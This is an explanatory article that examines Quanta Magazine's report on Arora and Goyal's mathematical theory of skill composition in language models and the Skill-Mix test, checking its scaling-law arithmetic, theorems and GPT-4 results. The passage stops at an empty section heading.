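# Quanta Magazine on Arora and Goyal's theory of skill composition in language models

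## What did Quanta report, and what dispute did it enter?

Quanta Magazine, which covers mathematics and basic science for general readers, published *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* by the science journalist Anil Ananthaswamy on 22 January 2024. The article describes a mathematical theory of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind. It also covers Skill-Mix, a test the two designed with colleagues to check some of the theory's predictions. According to the theory, a model that grows larger and trains on more text gets better at single language skills and at using several at once, in combinations that its training text probably never contained.

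Ananthaswamy presents this as evidence against a well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. The subheading makes the stronger claim that the biggest models "seem to learn enough skills to understand the words they're processing".

### Predicting the next word

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, and a model's size usually means the number of parameters it has. In training, the model receives a stretch of text, such as Ananthaswamy's example "Fuel costs an arm and a ___", and predicts the next word by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A well-trained model assigns most of the probability to "leg".

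Loss measures how far off a prediction was. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), the loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that word was "leg", a model that gave it a probability of 90 percent has a loss of about 0.1, using natural logarithms, and a model that gave it 1 percent has a loss of about 4.6. The training algorithm computes the loss, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the same text, and repeats this for possibly billions of sentences.

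Ananthaswamy simplifies a little by hiding only the last word of each sentence. In practice, the model predicts every word in turn from hundreds of words before it. Developers then measure the loss again on text they kept out of training. This loss is nearly the same as the training loss, because the training text is so vast that a model typically processes each piece only once or a few times. To write a reply, the trained model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far and predicts the next.

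This procedure doesn't specifically teach a model arithmetic, irony or how to reason about other people's beliefs. Yet large enough models solve elementary maths problems and answer questions about what somebody else is thinking, while smaller models with similar training fail at both. Researchers call this emergence. Arora asks in the article, "And can that emerge from just next-word prediction?"

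Arora and Goyal's paper gives several reasons why the question was hard to answer. There was no agreed definition of a language skill, so nobody could say exactly what was emerging. Many abilities also seemed to improve at about the same time, and a theory would have to explain the connection. Tracing the effect of training through the network itself looked close to hopeless. Ananthaswamy leaves out the paper's qualification that improvement on most tasks is gradual, even where a graph on a logarithmic scale shows something like a jump. Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is the more correct term.

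### Where the parrot came from

Sceptics answered the puzzle by saying there was less to explain than people thought. Their slogan, "stochastic parrots", came from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru of Black in AI, and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and gave her affiliation as "The Aether".

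Bender and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether language models can be too big, and most of the paper is about that question. They begin with environmental harm, citing an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. They then argue that a large quantity of training text is not necessarily representative. The developers of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, collected its training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men. They also argue that nobody is accountable for what is in a corpus too large to document. Another of their concerns is harm to people, such as a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They advise developers to budget for documentation and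 to collect only as much text as the budget covers.

The parrot appears at the end of a passage on why machine text seems coherent. There Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It does so according to probabilistic information about how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

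The definition starts from the idea that a language pairs forms with meanings. A training corpus contains only the forms, so the authors conclude that a model trained on it has no access to the meanings and no intention to communicate. In their view, readers supply the sense they find in its output. People habitually imagine the person behind the words they read, even when the writer is a stranger or long dead, and they do the same when there is no writer. The authors were also not persuaded by high scores on tests of language understanding, since other researchers had found that models were exploiting accidental cues in the test questions.

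The definition allows for new sentences, since a system that stitches forms together by probability can easily produce one that nobody has written before. By 2023, though, people were also using the phrase to claim that models copy. Arora and Goyal cite the 2021 paper for the view that "all learned behaviors were already present somewhere" in the training corpus. Ananthaswamy draws on both the definition and the claim about copying when he describes models as generating text "only by combining information they have already seen" and without reference to meaning. Evidence that a model has produced something new bears directly on the claim about copying, but much less obviously on the claim about meaning.

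People still argue over the phrase. In a close reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and points to updates that both Bender and Mitchell published that year. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the history of that term, Bender (2026) classifies large language models as "synthetic media generating machines".

### Why Hinton wanted the matter settled

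Ananthaswamy begins with a 2023 conversation between the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had recently left Google to talk about the dangers of AI. Shortly before the conversation, he had signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng doubted the risk. In his newsletter, The Batch, the week after the statement (*Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI; LAION Tests Copyright Law*), he noted that scientists he respected had signed it and promised to talk with people who saw the danger and report back.

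Hinton's worry in the conversation was partly about politics. In *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, by the Indian technology outlet AIM, he observes that governments will turn to researchers for technical opinions. If the researchers disagree, others can "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". Climate science came up as a comparison, because researchers there broadly agreed that the planet had warmed and that human activity was the main cause. AI researchers had no such agreement and were closer to being split into factions.

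The factions disagreed partly over whether chatbots understand what they are saying. "Clearly, some people believe they do," Hinton told Ng, "and some people believe they are just stochastic parrots." He thought the field would not "come to a consensus about dangers" while that disagreement lasted. Arora and Goyal describe the parrot view as a contrarian one that plays down safety concerns, since new behaviour in a bigger model is less of a worry if everything the model does was already somewhere in its training text.

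According to AIM, Hinton objected that people who speak of "just statistics" tend to imagine a program counting which words occur together. A neural network instead turns words into features, which are internal numerical descriptions, and predicts the next word from how these features interact. Hinton regards this process as understanding. In the abstract of a later MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he refers to "the crazy idea that LLMs are just stochastic parrots".

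### From a theory to a magazine story

Arora and Goyal released their theory in July 2023. In October, *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) described a test that measures how many skills a chatbot can combine in a short text. Arora and Goyal were among the paper's six authors. The introduction first criticizes existing tests, which models can pass because similar questions were in their training data. It then discusses the same Hinton–Ng conversation that Ananthaswamy would use three months later, and summarizes it as a disagreement among experts about whether models "actually understand the world, or at a minimum produce novel thoughts or 'behavior'" absent from the training corpus. Next, it lists the properties that a better test should have, including the ability to reveal the kind of novelty Hinton was asking about.

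Yu and colleagues took up the second, more modest half of the disagreement. They say it is unclear what it would mean in general for a model to be more than a parrot. For their own purposes, they define it without reference to meaning, as correctly using combinations of skills and topic that the model "had not seen in the training corpus".

In the same month, Hinton gave a public lecture in Toronto on whether chatbots understand what they are doing and on the existential risks of AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. Arora (2023), in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, a short talk dated 9 December, presented both Princeton papers as relevant to "whether or not they do understand us". Arora described the parrot view as the belief that AI systems "just repeat the things they've seen in the training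 data", and wondered how many people still held it. He said the Skill-Mix calculation showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was not a stochastic parrot. He added that Hinton had written to him about the work and was mentioning it in interviews. Hinton appears twice in the Quanta article, at the start as someone who wants the question answered and near the end as an expert who thinks Arora's team has answered it.

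Between those two appearances, Ananthaswamy tells the story in the order in which the researchers worked. After the puzzle of emergence, he introduces random graphs, which are networks whose points are connected by chance. As connections become more likely, such a network can change abruptly. For instance, almost all the isolated points disappear past a certain threshold. Mathematicians have studied these thresholds for decades, and Arora and Goyal hoped to use their tools on language models, which also seemed to change suddenly and are too complicated to analyse directly. Their network has two rows of points, one for pieces of text, from a paragraph to a few pages long, and one for skills. A line connects a piece of text to each skill a reader needs to understand it. The article's examples of skills are understanding the word "because", dividing two numbers and detecting irony.

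The next obstacle was that companies such as OpenAI do not publish their training data, and the data for future models does not yet exist. The researchers instead used scaling laws, formulas that describe how loss falls as models and their training data grow. (Ananthaswamy dates the discovery of this pattern to 2021, but Arora and Goyal cite earlier work, including papers from 2017 and 2020.) They argue that a model with lower loss understands more texts, which implies greater competence at single skills and, in turn, at several skills together.

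The argument against calling models parrots depends on the number of possible skill combinations. If there are 1,000 skills, Ananthaswamy writes, there are about a trillion ways to combine four of them, far too many for a model to have seen them all. A trillion is 1,000 to the fourth power, which counts different orderings of the same four skills separately. Counting each set once gives about 41 billion, which is still enormous.

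The last part of the article describes Skill-Mix, a test in which a chatbot must write a few sentences on a random topic that display several randomly chosen skills. GPT-4 completed some tasks that required six skills. Two outside experts, Hinton and the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research, agree that such a model goes beyond parroting. Nobody in the article argues against this conclusion. Ananthaswamy asked Bender to comment, but she declined for lack of time. Arora adds that the work is about originality and does not address whether what a model writes is accurate.

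Ananthaswamy is more confident that the largest language models are not stochastic parrots than that they understand. He first writes that the theory "suggests" they are not parrots, but soon says Arora's team has "made a strong case" that they are not just repeating what they have seen. Later he writes that a model able to combine four skills out of a thousand is "very likely not a stochastic parrot". On understanding, he writes only that the research "may have intimations of an answer", that models combine skills "in a manner that hints at understanding", and that GPT-4's sentences display skills that "add up to what some would argue is understanding". The headline and subheading instead present understanding as the main news, softened only by "suggests" and "seem", and the subheading treats the parrot question as settled with the phrase "Far from being 'stochastic parrots'".

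## How does the theory get from scaling laws to combined skills?

Arora and Goyal start with experimental measurements of how fast a language model's prediction error falls as the model grows. They add two assumptions about language and prove what follows for the model's skills, without trying to explain how a neural network learns.

### From loss to misunderstanding

The scaling law they use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and then one called Chinchilla. For a model with N parameters, trained on T tokens (words or fragments of words), they estimated the loss per token as

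L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of language. Often several words could come next, so even a perfect model would have that much loss. The other two terms make up the excess loss, which comes from having too few parameters and too little data.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula then gives an excess loss of about 0.25, of which 0.08 comes from the parameter term and 0.16 from the data term. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, the first term shrinks by a factor of 2.2 and the second by 1.9, so the excess loss halves to about 0.12. The total loss falls only about 6 percent, from 1.94 to 1.81, because most of it is loss that no model could avoid. Arora and Goyal think this is why people are puzzled that a tiny improvement in loss brings large changes in behaviour.

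The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With their corrected exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, a tenfold increase in both quantities would cut the excess loss by slightly more than half. The correction doesn't affect Arora and Goyal's argument, which uses only the general shape of the formula.

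To connect excess loss with misunderstanding, Arora and Goyal use a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could refer to either group. A human reader knows that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike violence, so the reader has no doubt that the councilmen were afraid. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that question is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. All of that loss is excess, because a human would have no uncertainty.

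Ordinary text doesn't contain such questions, but a model that cannot work out who "they" are will often mispredict nearby words. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so this weakness would produce excess loss in many places. A model with less excess loss therefore has less room for the weakness. Chen and Arora (2024) recall in their Princeton lecture *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding* that researchers considered such tests hard for many years, until a tenfold increase in scale made them trivial within a year or two.

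### Two assumptions about language

The skill graph, the paper's network linking text-pieces to the skills they require, expresses this intuition mathematically. Even Winograd's single sentence requires resolving the pronoun, understanding "because", and knowing something about councils, permits and demonstrations. The model's competence on a skill is the share of text-pieces requiring that skill for which the model answers the comprehension questions correctly.

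Arora and Goyal assume that every text-piece requires the same number of skills, m, and that each skill is an independent random draw from the common pool. Some unknown process then writes a text that needs exactly those skills. Real writing mixes skills less thoroughly. A tax form, for example, may need division but rarely needs irony. Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by splitting the corpus into clusters such as newspapers, science and code. Within a cluster the draws are still random, and the theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls in each one. The theory depends heavily on random mixing, because if skills do mix this way, a combination missing from the training data is no more unusual than one that appears there.

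The second assumption concerns cloze questions, which are multiple-choice questions inserted into a text to test whether the model has understood it. Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on these questions is within a factor of about 1.1 of the excess loss on ordinary next-word prediction. In support, they prove that for any point in a text there is a two-way question on which the model's error rate is at most √(2ε), where ε is the excess loss at that point. This supports the assumption only weakly, because the question they construct asks whether the next word is in list (a) or list (b), which hardly tests comprehension, and because the bound is loose. An excess loss of only 0.02 allows a 20 percent error rate.

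A corpus alone is also not enough to check the assumption, because measuring excess loss requires knowing how uncertain human readers would be at each word. Some skills also fit the multiple-choice format badly. The paper's example is irony, because one of the answer choices would explain the joke. Irony is also the skill that Quanta Magazine uses to illustrate the theory.

### Why averaging is not enough

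A text-piece counts as failed if the model's total loss on its cloze questions is at least one half. If the average loss is 0.05, at most 10 percent of text-pieces can have failed. This does not guarantee that about 10 percent of the texts for each skill have failed, even though skills were assigned to texts at random.

That would follow if the failures were unrelated to the skills, but what the model learned from its sample of the language affects where it fails. A model that is poor at irony will fail on ironic texts. The average failure rate across all skills may still be 10 percent even if the rate for some skills is far higher. Because nobody knows where the errors fall, Arora and Goyal allow them to fall on any set of texts, including the worst possible one.

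Their Theorem 8 limits the damage. Let θ be the share of texts that have failed. The theorem guarantees that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have no more than a share βθ of their texts among the failures. Here α is the share of skills left without a guarantee, and β is how many times worse than average a skill with the guarantee can be. The guarantee holds for every pair of α and β, with β above 1 and αβ below 1, that satisfies

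D(βα‖α) > H(θ) / (mθ)

This form of the condition comes from collecting terms in the paper's longer sum. H(θ) is the binary entropy, −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). D(x‖α) is the binary relative entropy, x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)), which measures how far the proportion x is from α. Logarithms are base 2.

The two sides of the inequality come from comparing two very large numbers. Let n be the number of text-pieces. The failed ones have a total of mθn lines to skills. If we pick a group containing a share α of the skills, about a share α of those lines should go to that group by chance. For the whole group to be more than β times worse than average, it must receive more than a share βα of the lines. For one particular set of texts and one particular group of skills, the probability of this is very small, roughly 2 to the power −mθn·D(βα‖α).

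However, the errors could fall on any of roughly 2 to the power H(θ)n sets of texts. The choice of skill group has little effect on this estimate, because the theory assumes far fewer skills than texts. Multiplying the number of sets by the probability for each gives the expected number of bad cases. When the inequality holds, that number is close to zero, so a random skill graph almost certainly contains no set of errors that would ruin too many skills at once.

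With m = 8 and α = 0.2, the guarantee covers 80 percent of skills. If the model fails on 10 percent of texts, H(θ) is 0.469, the right-hand side is 0.586, and the smallest β that satisfies the condition is about 3.07. For at least 80 percent of skills, the model therefore fails on at most about 31 percent of the texts that use them. If it fails on only 5 percent of texts overall, the right-hand side rises to 0.716, β rises to about 3.30, and the limit falls to about 16.5 percent.

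Simple averaging would have given a weaker guarantee. If the average is 10 percent, no more than a fifth of the skills can be above 50 percent. The random graph lowers that 50 percent limit to 31 percent. The size of the improvement depends on how many skills each text needs. With four skills the limit would be 40 percent, and with sixteen it would be 24 percent. Arora and Goyal infer that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text, if loss falls equally fast on both.

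These error rates are lower than the formula gives for Chinchilla. If the cloze assumption holds literally, a model with an excess loss of 0.25 can fail on about half of all texts, and with m = 8 the theorem then guarantees nothing for 80 percent of skills. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's excess loss is closer to 0.16, which still allows errors on about 80 percent of a skill's texts. The theorem is more useful for comparing models of different sizes than for showing that a particular model is competent.

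### From single skills to pairs

Corollary 13 covers that comparison. Suppose the larger model has half the loss of the smaller one, so the limit on failed texts drops from 10 percent to 5. If the texts are joined in random pairs, and a pair counts as failed when either text has failed, at most 10 percent of pairs can fail.

Each joined piece requires sixteen skills, which we can sort into eight pairs, four from each text. If we treat every pair as a single composite skill, each piece requires eight of them and 10 percent of pieces have failed, which are the same numbers we started with for single skills. Theorem 8 therefore gives the same guarantee for pairs, now that the loss is halved, as it gave for single skills before. At least 80 percent of pairs have at most about 31 percent of their pieces in error.

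Arora and Goyal don't specify how to sort the skills into pairs, but it matters that both skills in a pair come from the same text, because a pair split between two unrelated texts would require no combining. With pairs from the same text, the result is also conservative, since a joined piece can fail because of the other text in it.

When the excess loss falls by a factor of k, the guarantee that held for single skills holds for combinations of k skills. If every tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, the guarantee extends to pairs after the first increase, to combinations of four after the second, and to combinations of eight after the third. It can't extend beyond m, the number of skills each text requires, because a text that requires eight skills can't test nine together. The proof doesn't require the model to have seen each combination in training, and Arora and Goyal use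 this fact in the debate over whether language models are "stochastic parrots."

The theory counts a model's failure on a text against every skill the text requires, even if only one shaky skill caused it. Arora and Goyal therefore don't have to define what a skill is or what it means to combine two of them. For the same reason, their theorem describes success on texts that require several skills, but not any process inside the model that combines them.

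### How the article differs from the paper

Quanta Magazine explains the overall route well, from lower loss to fewer failed texts to greater competence, but it is less reliable on the role of random graphs. The proof doesn't use the sudden transitions in random graphs that Ananthaswamy presents as a way to model unexpected abilities. Every text has m lines from the start, and the randomness lets Arora and Goyal count bad cases. They mention a threshold only once, remarking in passing that the analysis begins to apply only when θ drops below 1, which they associate with the first signs of improvement.

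He also writes that combinations of skills "develop connections" to texts as a model grows. In the paper, the graph describes the language and stays the same for every model, but a larger model fails on fewer texts. He describes a model as failing at a skill once it fails on too many of the texts connected to it, whereas the paper measures competence on a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

Ananthaswamy makes a more consequential slip when he writes that scaling up a model's parameters "or training data" by an order of magnitude takes it from one skill to two. The "or" should be "and", because a tenfold increase halves the excess loss only if it applies to both. With the original Chinchilla constants, ten times the parameters alone would reduce Chinchilla's excess loss by 18 percent, and ten times the data alone by 31 percent. Even infinitely many parameters would remove only about a third of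 it. Developers have good reason to increase both together anyway. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that, because the scaling law's two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with the computing budget. Arora and Goyal's paper may have contributed to the mistake, since its list of takeaways mentions only "model parameters". The lecture by Chen and Arora mentions both, as "LLM size and dataset".

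Ananthaswamy also presents a minimum as a forecast. He writes that the larger model "will become similarly competent" at two skills, and that in tests the models behaved almost exactly as expected. Corollary 13 gives only a minimum, and Arora and Goyal note that actual gains could be higher, so a model that improved much faster would be just as consistent with it. In his lecture slides, though, Arora also calls the doubling of skills the theory's "main prediction", while on another slide he describes the theorem as giving "minimum guaranteed competence".

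The last difference is in what the model does with text. In the article, the larger model becomes competent at "generating text" that requires two skills. The theorem covers only answering questions about existing text from the same distribution as the training data. Arora and Goyal leave generation and dialogue to future work. Skill-Mix has models write text, so it tests an unproved extension of the theory.

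### Models that do have a threshold

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) develops the kind of theory that the article's introduction to random graphs suggests. It keeps the skill graph but adds a learning process. In the simplest version, a learner picks up a new skill only from a text whose other skills it already knows. Each new skill makes other texts easier to learn from, which can start a cascade. When texts require four skills on average, the cascade begins at about 1.5 training texts per skill, and the share of texts that the learner fails to understand then drops sharply.

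Nayak and Varshney (2024) build on that work in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*. They note that emergence in Arora and Goyal's framework involves no phase transition. In their own model, a learner acquires concepts from texts and skills from concepts, and two skills become linked when their concepts occur together often enough. Once skills average more than about one link each, most of the linked skills join into a single large network, called a giant component. The ability to combine most pairs of skills then appears abruptly as the computing budget grows. Real performance curves are often smoother, which Nayak and Varshney attribute to tasks that draw on skills of different difficulty, each with its own threshold.

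Nayak and Varshney also derive the rule that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which Arora and Goyal take from experiment. To do so, they have to assume that a model that has learned to combine skill A with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. This assumption already includes much of the compositional generalization (the correct use of known elements in new combinations) that Arora and Goyal set out to derive.

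### Where scaling laws come from

Neither approach explains why loss falls along a power law, or why the exponents have the values they do. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exponent for data from two properties of a text: how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is known, and how quickly the statistical connection between two words weakens with distance. On this account, more data helps mainly by letting a model use words further back.

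Their exponents are 0.185 for simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and both match the learning curves of models they trained. At those rates, halving the excess loss would take about 40 times as much data for the stories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia. The models were small and used only a few tens of words of context, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems. But they suggest that the "ten times" figure depends on the training data and methods. Corollary 13 still holds with a different number, but each doubling could require a much larger increase in scale.

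Repeating the tenfold step also means relying on the formula well beyond the models used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that a small neural network fitted the original Chinchilla data considerably better than the formula did.

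In their main experiment, they trained small networks built like language models to predict random walks, which move at each step from one point of a random graph to a randomly chosen neighbour. The walks contain no grammar, facts or power laws of their own, and the best possible prediction needs only a table of which points are neighbours. Loss still fell along a power law as the networks and the data grew, so a scaling law is not a sign that a model is acquiring anything like comprehension. Arora and Goyal's argument connects scaling laws to comprehension only through its assumptions about cloze questions and the random mixing of skills.

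## What did the Skill-Mix test show about text absent from the training data?

Yu and colleagues wanted to test whether a chatbot can write something that its training data didn't contain, so they needed tasks that nobody was likely to have set before. Their test, Skill-Mix, picks k skills at random from a list of 101 and one topic at random from a list of 100. The chatbot then has to write a short text on that topic that displays all k skills.

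### How the test works

The example in Quanta Magazine combines four skills (k = 4) on the topic of duelling: metaphor, self-serving bias, common-knowledge physics and statistical syllogism, which means applying a generalization that is mostly true to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duellist, who calls the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and says victory is "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" (physics). The speaker claims to be nimble because most duellists of such renown are (statistical syllogism), and says only an uneven battlefield could explain a defeat (self-serving bias).

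A text combining k skills may have at most k − 1 sentences, so a model can't give each skill a sentence of its own. The researchers then ask each model to review and improve its first answer. GPT-4's first version of the boast had four sentences, one over the limit, and its second had three. The task is hard for people too. The researchers averaged more than seven minutes per question when they tried it with four skills.

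The skills come from textbooks on subjects such as logic, rhetoric and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). Each has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it almost certainly appears in a large model's training data. The prompt still gives a definition and an example. The topics, which include sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire, are written about fairly rarely. To stop developers from training models for the test, the researchers published only ten skills and ten topics.

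They also removed skills that appear in almost any text and skills that combine badly with others, so the remaining list favours skills that combine well. They dropped situational irony because it combines badly, although irony is the article's main example of a skill.

Another language model grades each text out of k + 3 points, with one point for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the sentence limit. A sample answer about sewing, modelled on real GPT-4 output, begins "If needles were the keys to crafting melodies". It gets no point for modus ponens, the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", because it never asserts P.

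The chatbot writes three texts for each task. The grader marks each text three times, a majority vote decides each point, and only the best text counts. The full-marks rate is the share of tasks on which the best text earns every point. GPT-4 graded 100 tasks at each value of k for nearly every model, and LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, graded 30.

### What GPT-4 scored

Yu and colleagues scored the answers under three rules, the first being the basic rule above. A stricter rule gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name, since a character can complain of a "red herring" without the text containing one. The strictest rule also leaves out 17 skills that occur in at least 5 percent of ordinary text samples. With GPT-4 as the grader, the full-marks rates were as follows.

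| Model and scoring rule | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic rule | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, no points for named skills | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-4, also without common skills | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, basic rule | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, no points for named skills | 43% | 10% | 1% | 0% | not tested |
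| GPT-3.5, also without common skills | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

GPT-4 was far ahead. Even under the basic rule, no other model in the test got above 22 percent with three skills.

Arora told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 passes six-skill tests "about 10% to 15% of the time". None of the three six-skill rates, 29, 19 and 8 percent, falls in that range. All three date from October 2023, and the version that Yu and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024 repeats them. Arora may have meant the success rate for a single text. If at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 29 percent of the time, each attempt succeeds about 11 percent of the time. But neither version of the paper reports a rate for single texts.

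### Was the text new?

The number of possible skill combinations isn't enough to establish that a model's text is novel without some estimate of how rare the skills are. Ananthaswamy bases his argument for novelty on a trillion combinations of four skills, but there are only about 41 billion if order is ignored. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a public training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, has up to 50 billion sentences. A corpus that size could in principle contain most of the combinations.

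The researchers made that estimate by taking random three-sentence passages from RedPajama and asking GPT-4 whether a given skill or topic was present. Leaving out the common skills, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that an average skill appears in at most 1.44 percent of passages. For an average topic the limit was 0.22 percent. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of all possible combinations that the corpus contains is at most

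(skill frequency)^k × (topic frequency) × (number of sentences)

For five skills this is 0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5×10^10, or about 0.068. For six skills it is about 0.001. So at most 7 percent of five-skill combinations and 0.1 percent of six-skill combinations would appear in the corpus.

The next step is to assume the worst case, that GPT-4 succeeds on every combination the corpus contains. Any successes beyond that number must be new. For more than a third of the successes to be new, the full-marks rate has to exceed one and a half times the share of combinations in the corpus. That threshold is about 0.10 for five skills and 0.0015 for six. Under the strictest rule, GPT-4 scored 0.12 and 0.08, above both thresholds. Even in this worst case, about 43 percent of its five-skill successes and 99 percent of its six-skill successes would be new.

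The five-skill result is fragile. Removing 17 skills would leave about 39 of the original 100 tasks at k = 5, if the researchers filtered those tasks rather than drawing new ones, as their description suggests. A score of 12 percent would then mean about five successes, and the gap between 12 and 10 percent would be less than one task. At k = 6, about 32 tasks would remain, with only two or three successes, but even one success would be 3 percent, twenty times the threshold.

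The calculation's largest assumption is that skills appear in text independently of one another. Yu and colleagues checked this only for pairs of skills, because checking larger groups becomes impractical. Real texts probably violate the assumption, since an argumentative newspaper column is likely to contain several fallacies at once. At k = 5, the corpus could account for all of GPT-4's successes if combinations were only 1.8 times as common as independence implies, but at k = 6 they would have to be about 80 times as common.

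The frequencies come from three-sentence passages, but an answer with six skills can have five sentences, and longer passages have room for more skills. If each frequency increases in proportion to length, the share of six-skill combinations in the corpus rises from 0.1 to about 3.5 percent, and GPT-4 still passes. For five-skill combinations in four-sentence passages, the share rises from 7 to 38 percent, and GPT-4 fails.

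RedPajama also only stands in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed. In his December 2023 talk, Arora put the training data at "about 10 trillion", presumably tokens, and based his argument on GPT-4's results with five skills. With that much data and the paper's own frequencies, the five-skill threshold rises from 10 to 85 percent, far above a score of 12 percent. The six-skill threshold rises only to about 1.2 percent, which GPT-4 still easily exceeds.

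With both the longer passages and the larger corpus, however, the training data could contain as many as 29 percent of six-skill combinations, and the guarantee fails there too. Copying would still be an odd explanation for GPT-4's results, because the guarantee assumes that a model can reproduce, on demand, any combination that occurs even once among trillions of words. Without that assumption, most of the six-skill successes were probably new, since most six-skill combinations would still be missing from the corpus. For six skills, Hinton's statement in the article that the combinations "almost certainly did not occur in the training data" is a little strong but defensible, while the article's own phrase, "statistically impossible", is too strong to defend.

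### Can GPT-4 grade itself?

The scores also depend on the grader, and GPT-4 graded its own work. Arora told Quanta Magazine that this is fair because the model has no memory of writing the text, but a model can still give higher scores to text in its own style without that memory.

Yu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70B favoured its own model family when grading. With three skills, it gave full marks to the smaller LLaMA-2-7B on 33 percent of tasks and to Mistral-7B, from another company, on 17 percent. GPT-4 gave neither full marks on any task. The October 2023 version of the paper also reports a similar but smaller bias in the GPT family, but the conference version omits this. GPT-4's grading of its own answers has some support from LLaMA-2-70B. With six skills, GPT-4 gave itself full marks on 29 percent of tasks and LLaMA-2-70B gave it full marks on 27 percent, though LLaMA-2-70B was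 generally the more generous grader.

The researchers also compared the models' grading with that of five doctoral students and postdocs who work on language models. These people graded five GPT-4 texts with four skills each, on 35 separate points in all. Their grades differed from one another by an average standard deviation of 0.26 on a point worth 1. GPT-4's grades differed from the human average by 0.26 and LLaMA-2's by 0.27, so the researchers considered both models reasonable graders.

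This study is too small to settle much, and because GPT-4 wrote all five texts, it can't show whether GPT-4 grades its own writing more generously than other models' writing. Human graders awarded the point for making sense less often than the machine graders, which gave it to more than 90 percent of texts. A text needs every point to count as a success, so human graders might well have given full marks less often.

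### Did the models behave "almost exactly as expected"?

That is how Ananthaswamy describes the results. Under the theory, larger models should combine more skills, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5. But the theory predicts how much improvement comes with a given increase in scale, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so nobody can tell from these two models whether ten times the scale doubled the number of skills combined.

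The three LLaMA-2 models are a better test, since Meta published their sizes and trained them on the same data. With two skills, the model with 7 billion parameters earned full marks 5 percent of the time, the 13-billion model 22 percent and the 70-billion model 28 percent. With three skills the rates were 0, 5 and 2 percent, and with four they were 0, 2 and 0. The improvement with size is clear only for two skills. With three and four, the middle model beat the largest, although Yu and colleagues write that the larger LLaMA-2 models scored better on every metric for every number of skills. The reversal is probably noise, or an effect of models naming the skills, because it disappears when named skills earn no points.

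Even a clean trend would not have tested the predicted doubling, because the largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest but no more data. By the Chinchilla formula, that difference reduces excess loss by about 30 percent, but the theory requires it to halve. Size was also a poor guide to performance across developers. Falcon-180B scored 27 percent with two skills and zero with three, while Xwin-LM-70B, with well under half the parameters, scored 42 and 22 percent. The experiment agrees with the theory's general direction, but it wasn't precise enough to support the phrase "almost exactly".

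### Teaching small models to combine skills

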